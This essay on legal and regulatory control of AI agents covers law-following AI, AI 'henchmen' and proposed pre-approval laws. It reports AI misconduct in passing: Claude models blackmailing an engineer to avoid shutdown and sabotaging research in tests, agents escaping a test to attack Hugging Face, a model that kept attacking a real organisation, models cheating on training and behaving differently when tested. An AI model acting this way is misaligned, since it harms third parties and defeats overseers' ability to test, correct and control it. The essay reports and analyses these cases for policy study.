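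Some people may try to give AI systems legal personhood without new laws. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could set up an American limited liability company, have it agree to do whatever a program decides, and then leave it with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has no members. Brensing (2026), who favours legal personhood for AI, is developing a pilot that would use limited companies in the European Union.

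## Preventing violations by design and by prior approval

Fines, damages and prison sentences come after a violation, even when they are meant to prevent the next one. Lawmakers could also act before a violation, by requiring developers to build AI agents that refuse to break the law or by forbidding anyone to use a dangerous model until a regulator has approved it. Whether the first approach can work depends partly on what it means to obey a law.

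### Holmes's bad man and Hart's internal point of view

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told law students to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a person sees a parking fine as only a price, and a low one on average if wardens rarely check. Holmes thought this view would help lawyers predict what courts would do, but he was not recommending the attitude itself.

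H.L.A. Hart, whose definition of punishment Abbott and Sarch use, objected that this leaves out how most people treat rules. For a driver who accepts the traffic laws, a red light is a reason to stop, and anyone who drives through it deserves criticism. Hart called this the internal point of view. It doesn't require any particular feeling about the law, and some people take it out of habit. A driver with this point of view waits at a red light even on an empty road, when the bad man would drive through.

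Legislators can raise the fine for driving through a red light, but they have much less influence over whether people respect traffic law. AI developers have more control, because they shape how a model tends to behave before anyone uses it, and every copy starts with the same tendencies. Legislators could therefore require developers to build models that respect the law rather than obey it only to avoid penalties.

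Because the internal point of view shows in how someone uses a rule, investigators can look for signs of it in AI agents. The Hugging Face attack provides mixed evidence. The agent that vetoed an email to a dataset's owner as improper manipulation was holding another agent to a standard, much as Hart describes, but it did so on a message board full of stolen credentials. In the purchasing experiment, Gemini 3 Flash behaved more like the bad man, often breaking the rule once the fine was small and an audit unlikely.

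### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two kinds of agent loyal to their users. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when that helps the user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so the police have no reason to search the car. A law-following AI refuses to break the law for its user even if nobody would find out.

Liability alone could encourage developers to build henchmen, meaning AI agents that will break the law to serve the people they work for. A company that has to pay for its agent's wrongs has reason to prevent those that victims can detect and trace, but less reason to prevent the others. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to place duties on AI agents directly and to require developers to design agents that comply.

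An AI agent with legal duties would be a "legal actor", even if it had no rights. (A newborn baby has rights but no duties.) At present, AI agents have no legal duties, so they can't break the law, just as a dog can't, and an instruction to obey the law, taken literally, requires nothing of them. If agents had duties, a breach might count as the wrongful act that courts need to hold a company vicariously liable.

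*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes another approach, designing agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI use similar wording to refer to the risk of a model doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The approach gives developers a standard without giving machines duties. But someone has to decide what the imagined human intended, which would also be a difficulty for Slabe's offence if legislators limited it to conduct that is criminal for humans.

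### Checking an instruction against the law

Earlier scholars mostly imagined that engineers would translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws as they are written. An agent could look up the relevant statutes and cases, reason about them, keep track of changes in the law, and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

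Suppose an American landlord tells an agent to advertise a flat, run credit checks, arrange viewings, and turn away anyone with children. The last part is usually illegal. A law-following agent could handle the instruction in five steps:

1. It separates the instruction into actions and looks up the rules for each. The landlord may run credit checks on applicants, for example, but has to notify those rejected because of them.
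2. It finds that the federal Fair Housing Act forbids most landlords to reject families with children.
3. It looks for exceptions. The Act exempts some housing for older people, and landlords who live in a building with no more than four flats. But even those resident landlords may not advertise that they refuse children.
4. It asks the landlord whether an exception applies, and checks whether state law is stricter.
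5. If no exception applies, it does the lawful parts, refuses to screen out families, and tells the landlord why.

A henchman could find the same statute, but it would then estimate how likely a rejected family was to complain. It might leave "no children" out of the advertisement and ignore applications from parents, which would be hard to prove.

The law-following agent has limits too. The landlord could lie about living in the building, or take the list of applicants and reject the families personally. A human letting agent faces the same problems, and the law still requires them to refuse to take part in discrimination.

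### Who would enforce the duty

An AI agent without property can't pay a fine, so enforcement would fall mainly on people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines and civil liability for people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI henchmen. They also consider rules that would deny legal effect to some of the henchmen's actions, and technical measures to keep henchmen off large computing systems. In the most sensitive settings, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

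They think the case is strongest for government. Officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of damages deters them less. Governments also depend on employees who can refuse unlawful orders. In 1973, two senior officials left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official dismissed the prosecutor that evening, but the refusals caused a public outcry. A court later ruled the dismissal illegal. AI henchmen would have carried out the order, with no refusals to cause an outcry.

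The government would both buy the agents and enforce the requirement, so a president who wanted henchmen might also control the agency that tests whether agents follow the law. The requirement would protect citizens better if courts or the legislature could check the test results themselves.

### The argument of *Superintelligence and Law*

Kolt asks what happens to legal control if AI becomes superintelligent, meaning that it generally outperforms humans at intellectual and economically valuable work. Lawmakers could try to treat such systems as Holmes's bad man, by threatening to disable them, restrict their activities or confiscate their assets. Kolt sees three problems with this:

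- Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business.
- People may be unable to disable an agent that is more capable than they are.
- The threat may not deter the agent, because its motivations may be unlike those of a person or a company.

The third problem has the most evidence behind it, since models differ widely in how they respond to penalties. The first also applies to the alternative, because a company that would resist building an agent that loses money when it breaks the law may also resist building one that turns down profitable but illegal deals. The second is a reason to get an agent's dispositions right before it becomes too powerful to stop, but it doesn't make that easier.

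Kolt thinks an agent that took Hart's internal point of view would comply without the threat of sanctions, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI system the world's financial data and laws and telling it to maximise profit legally. Schneier expected it to find new loopholes, some too complicated for people to recognise. Sanctions do little about this because the system isn't breaking any rule that people can identify.

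Respecting a law's purpose is difficult even for judges. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Learned Hand, the judge in the barge and tugboat cases, wrote that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, but he ruled against a taxpayer whose company reorganisation had no purpose except avoiding tax. An AI agent would have to tell ordinary tax planning from such a scheme, often without being able to ask a judge.

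Kolt regards it as an open question whether anyone can build an agent that accepts the law in Hart's sense, seeing itself as bound by it. Researchers can test whether an agent commits insider trading or infringes copyright, and can sometimes reduce violations just by telling it to comply. But models often detect tests and behave differently in them. A capable enough agent might also avoid obvious violations while committing others that its testers couldn't detect. For preventing harm, whether an agent accepts the law in Hart's sense matters less than whether it still obeys when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.

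Kolt suggests that governments could require developers to put the law into the documents that guide how their models behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and when Kolt wrote, breaking the law was not among them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that in principle every model's constitution could begin with a required section that takes precedence over the rest.

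### Vague laws and differences between countries

One of Kolt's examples is an agent that does market research by copying material from websites, which may violate their terms of service. In the United States, LinkedIn spent years in court fighting a company that copied its users' public profiles. In 2022, an appeals court held that the copying probably did not violate the federal hacking statute, but later that year a lower court found that it broke LinkedIn's terms. An agent asked in 2020 whether such copying was allowed could only have made an informed guess.

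O'Keefe and colleagues would allow law-following agents to take some legal risk, as people do. An agent that refused whenever it had any doubt would be useless to most businesses. But a model's mistake could do wider harm than a human lawyer's, which affects a few clients, because every copy of the model could repeat it on the same day. Kolt warns about this kind of error because a small number of models may underlie most agents.

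Laws also differ between countries. In Thailand, insulting the king carries up to 15 years in prison for each offence, while the US Constitution protects most such insults. If an American asked an agent to insult the king in an article that people in Thailand could read online, an agent that obeyed every country's laws would refuse, and the strictest country would decide what agents could write for everyone. An agent that followed only the law where its user lives would avoid this, but users could lie about where they live. Sometimes every option breaks some country's law, as when an American court orders a company to hand over records that European privacy law forbids it to send.

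O'Keefe and colleagues don't want agents to obey literally every law, though they are unsure which laws to include. They put most weight on central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of civil wrongs. This avoids many of the conflicts between jurisdictions, because theft, assault, fraud and breaking into a company's servers are illegal almost everywhere. The proposal therefore works best for the laws that people are least likely to dispute.

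### Unjust laws and the loss of discretion

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democracy, the law is a more legitimate guide for AI agents than values chosen by a company. The argument is strong when citizens can change the law, but weaker for people whom the law excludes. In 1956, Alabama prevented most of its Black citizens from voting, and its prosecutors used a 1921 law against boycotts to charge leaders of the Montgomery bus boycott, a protest against racial segregation. A law-following agent might have refused to organise the boycott's car pools.

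The agent could have decided that the boycott was worth the legal risk, since the 1921 law made an exception for boycotts with a "just cause". But an agent with that much freedom relies on its own judgment, or its developer's, about what is just. Developers could instead let agents refuse to help enforce a law they consider unjust, but not break it. That would have kept an agent from helping the prosecutors, but it wouldn't have helped the boycotters.

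Kolt raises a related concern about AI agents that enforce the law. Human police miss most minor offences and choose to ignore others, but AI agents might be able to detect and penalise every one. Kolt fears that this "perfect enforcement" would suppress civil disobedience and punish people before they could challenge a law in court. Two of the four women whose lawsuit ended bus segregation in Montgomery had been arrested for refusing to give up their seats. By contrast, O'Keefe and colleagues list scalable enforcement of public law among the benefits of their proposal.

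Building obedience into agents leaves even less room for discretion, because there is no violation for an officer to overlook. How much this matters depends on the design. In the simulated town, there was no crime when the software refused all four criminal actions, but that kind of barrier can't make exceptions for emergencies. A speed limiter, for example, slows a car that is taking a bleeding passenger to hospital. A law-following agent could let the driver speed, because the law often excuses people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm, but drivers could then lie about having an emergency.

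Existing law may also be a poor guide for powerful AI systems. Kolt describes billions of agents making rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together, without any agent breaking a law. AI is beginning to help write laws, too. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. Kolt warns that if agents came to draft the rules for agents, they might make those rules more lenient, and obeying the law would then restrain them less.

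### Whether trained values hold in new situations

The proposals for law-following AI depend on whether a model's training carries over to situations its developers did not anticipate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in these three kinds of test after different types of additional training.

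| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of those explained responses | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they included reasons. The advice conversations were the most surprising success, because the user had the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. They worked as well as the largest set of explained responses with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

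Training a model on the test scenarios can make its test score misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A regulator who saw only the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved.

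Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Such improvements lasted through later training. But Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a version of the sabotage test that gave it a name other than Claude. If this holds more widely, it could matter for businesses that rename their AI agents.

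Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models trained on identical examples can learn different values, depending on which description of the intended behaviour they were trained on first. A developer who wants a law-following agent therefore can't rely on examples of lawful conduct alone. The same examples might teach one model to respect the law and another to protect its user from lawsuits.

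This evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its models are safe, and it concerns ethical dilemmas more than legal questions. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), where he wrote for the team that studies how Anthropic's models work internally that alignment training often generalises poorly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

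Anthropic's own hacking tests are a reason for caution about the newer training methods. Kutasov and colleagues write that the company had used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which should include Claude Opus 4.7. In the tests, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real organisation and carried on. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, as OpenAI found had happened with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. Better training can make violations rarer, but nobody can yet use it to guarantee that a model will obey the law in a new situation.

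### Why some harms call for approval in advance

When it is uncertain whether a model will behave well, a government can let developers release it and punish them if the model does harm, or require them to show that it is safe before release. The second approach is most attractive when harm can't be undone. Paying damages doesn't bring back people who have died, and no company could pay for the largest catastrophes. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, even if a court later orders it to.

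Medicine provides the best-known example. In 1960, a company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety. Meanwhile, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. Some of the victims in other countries later won money through lawsuits.

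Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, applied similar reasoning to AI in a September letter to the Senate. It and other organisations cited the summer's incidents and asked for compulsory, independent evaluations before developers deploy advanced models, including for internal use. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican, said that developers should be able "to show they've done their homework" before wide use, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

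### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Maloy is one of three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the competing MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Neither had become law. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also do so, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table compares the two stronger proposals with American rules for aircraft and medicines.

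| | What must happen before use | Who does the testing |
|---|---|---|
| New airliner | The aviation regulator approves the design and each aircraft | Mostly the manufacturer, under the regulator's supervision |
| New medicine | The FDA finds it safe and effective | The manufacturer, which submits its results to the FDA |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator approves the model for release | Independent organisations |
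| SAFE AI Act draft | The model meets government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators working inside the company |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait until the regulator said yes. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Secretary would have to step in to block a model, though the model would still have to meet the standards. The default matters when a regulator is short of staff or unsure. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would have had to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. (Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the bill, on state laws.)

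A rule that applies only to release, such as a licence requirement, would not have covered the research model that led the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The SAFE AI Act draft also covers internal deployment, but the agents escaped during a test, and it is unclear whether a test would count as deployment. Aviation and medicine also regulate tests. A manufacturer needs a certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and a drug company must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. A similar rule for AI could require an inspector to check that a test environment is isolated before a developer runs a hacking test.

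The SAFE AI Act draft also goes beyond approving individual models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let a federal AI centre called CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a minimum of human oversight. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so approval would not shield them from lawsuits. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes further civil penalties for breaking the rules. Approval and punishment can therefore work together, much as a drug company can be sued over a medicine the FDA approved.

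### Cost, delay and what regulators know

Approval delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. If a model would bring society $10 million in benefits a day, a 60-day review costs $600 million. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe, and the review would catch half of such cases. The review then prevents $1 billion of expected harm, which justifies the delay. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the review prevents only $100 million, less than the delay costs. Much of the disagreement about licensing is about that probability, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

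Delaying approval can also cause deaths. Critics of the FDA have long argued that patients die while waiting for good drugs, and that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a bad drug but rarely for delaying a good one. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, after years of trials. An AI developer might replace its best model before a review that long ended. A model that finds weaknesses in software could also help protect hospitals, so withholding it could leave them less secure.

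The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application. A large AI developer could easily afford a similar fee, but a university or a small company might not. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring approval only for the most capable models. However, cheaper models eventually gain similar capabilities, so a threshold based on size or cost might eventually miss dangerous ones. An American approval requirement also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model online.

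Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. American officials approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved. Placing government evaluators inside AI companies would help. But the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions.

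AI is also harder to test than an aircraft or a drug, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it.

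A predictable test would also reward developers for training on it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the regulator could approve a model that behaved better only in the test. Examiners could keep some tests secret and change them often. They would also need to repeat tests after important changes, because a developer can update a model or give it new tools the day after approval, more easily than an airline can alter an aircraft's design.

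The SAFE AI Act draft would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The publication of the ExploitGym paper, the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit all happened within seven months.
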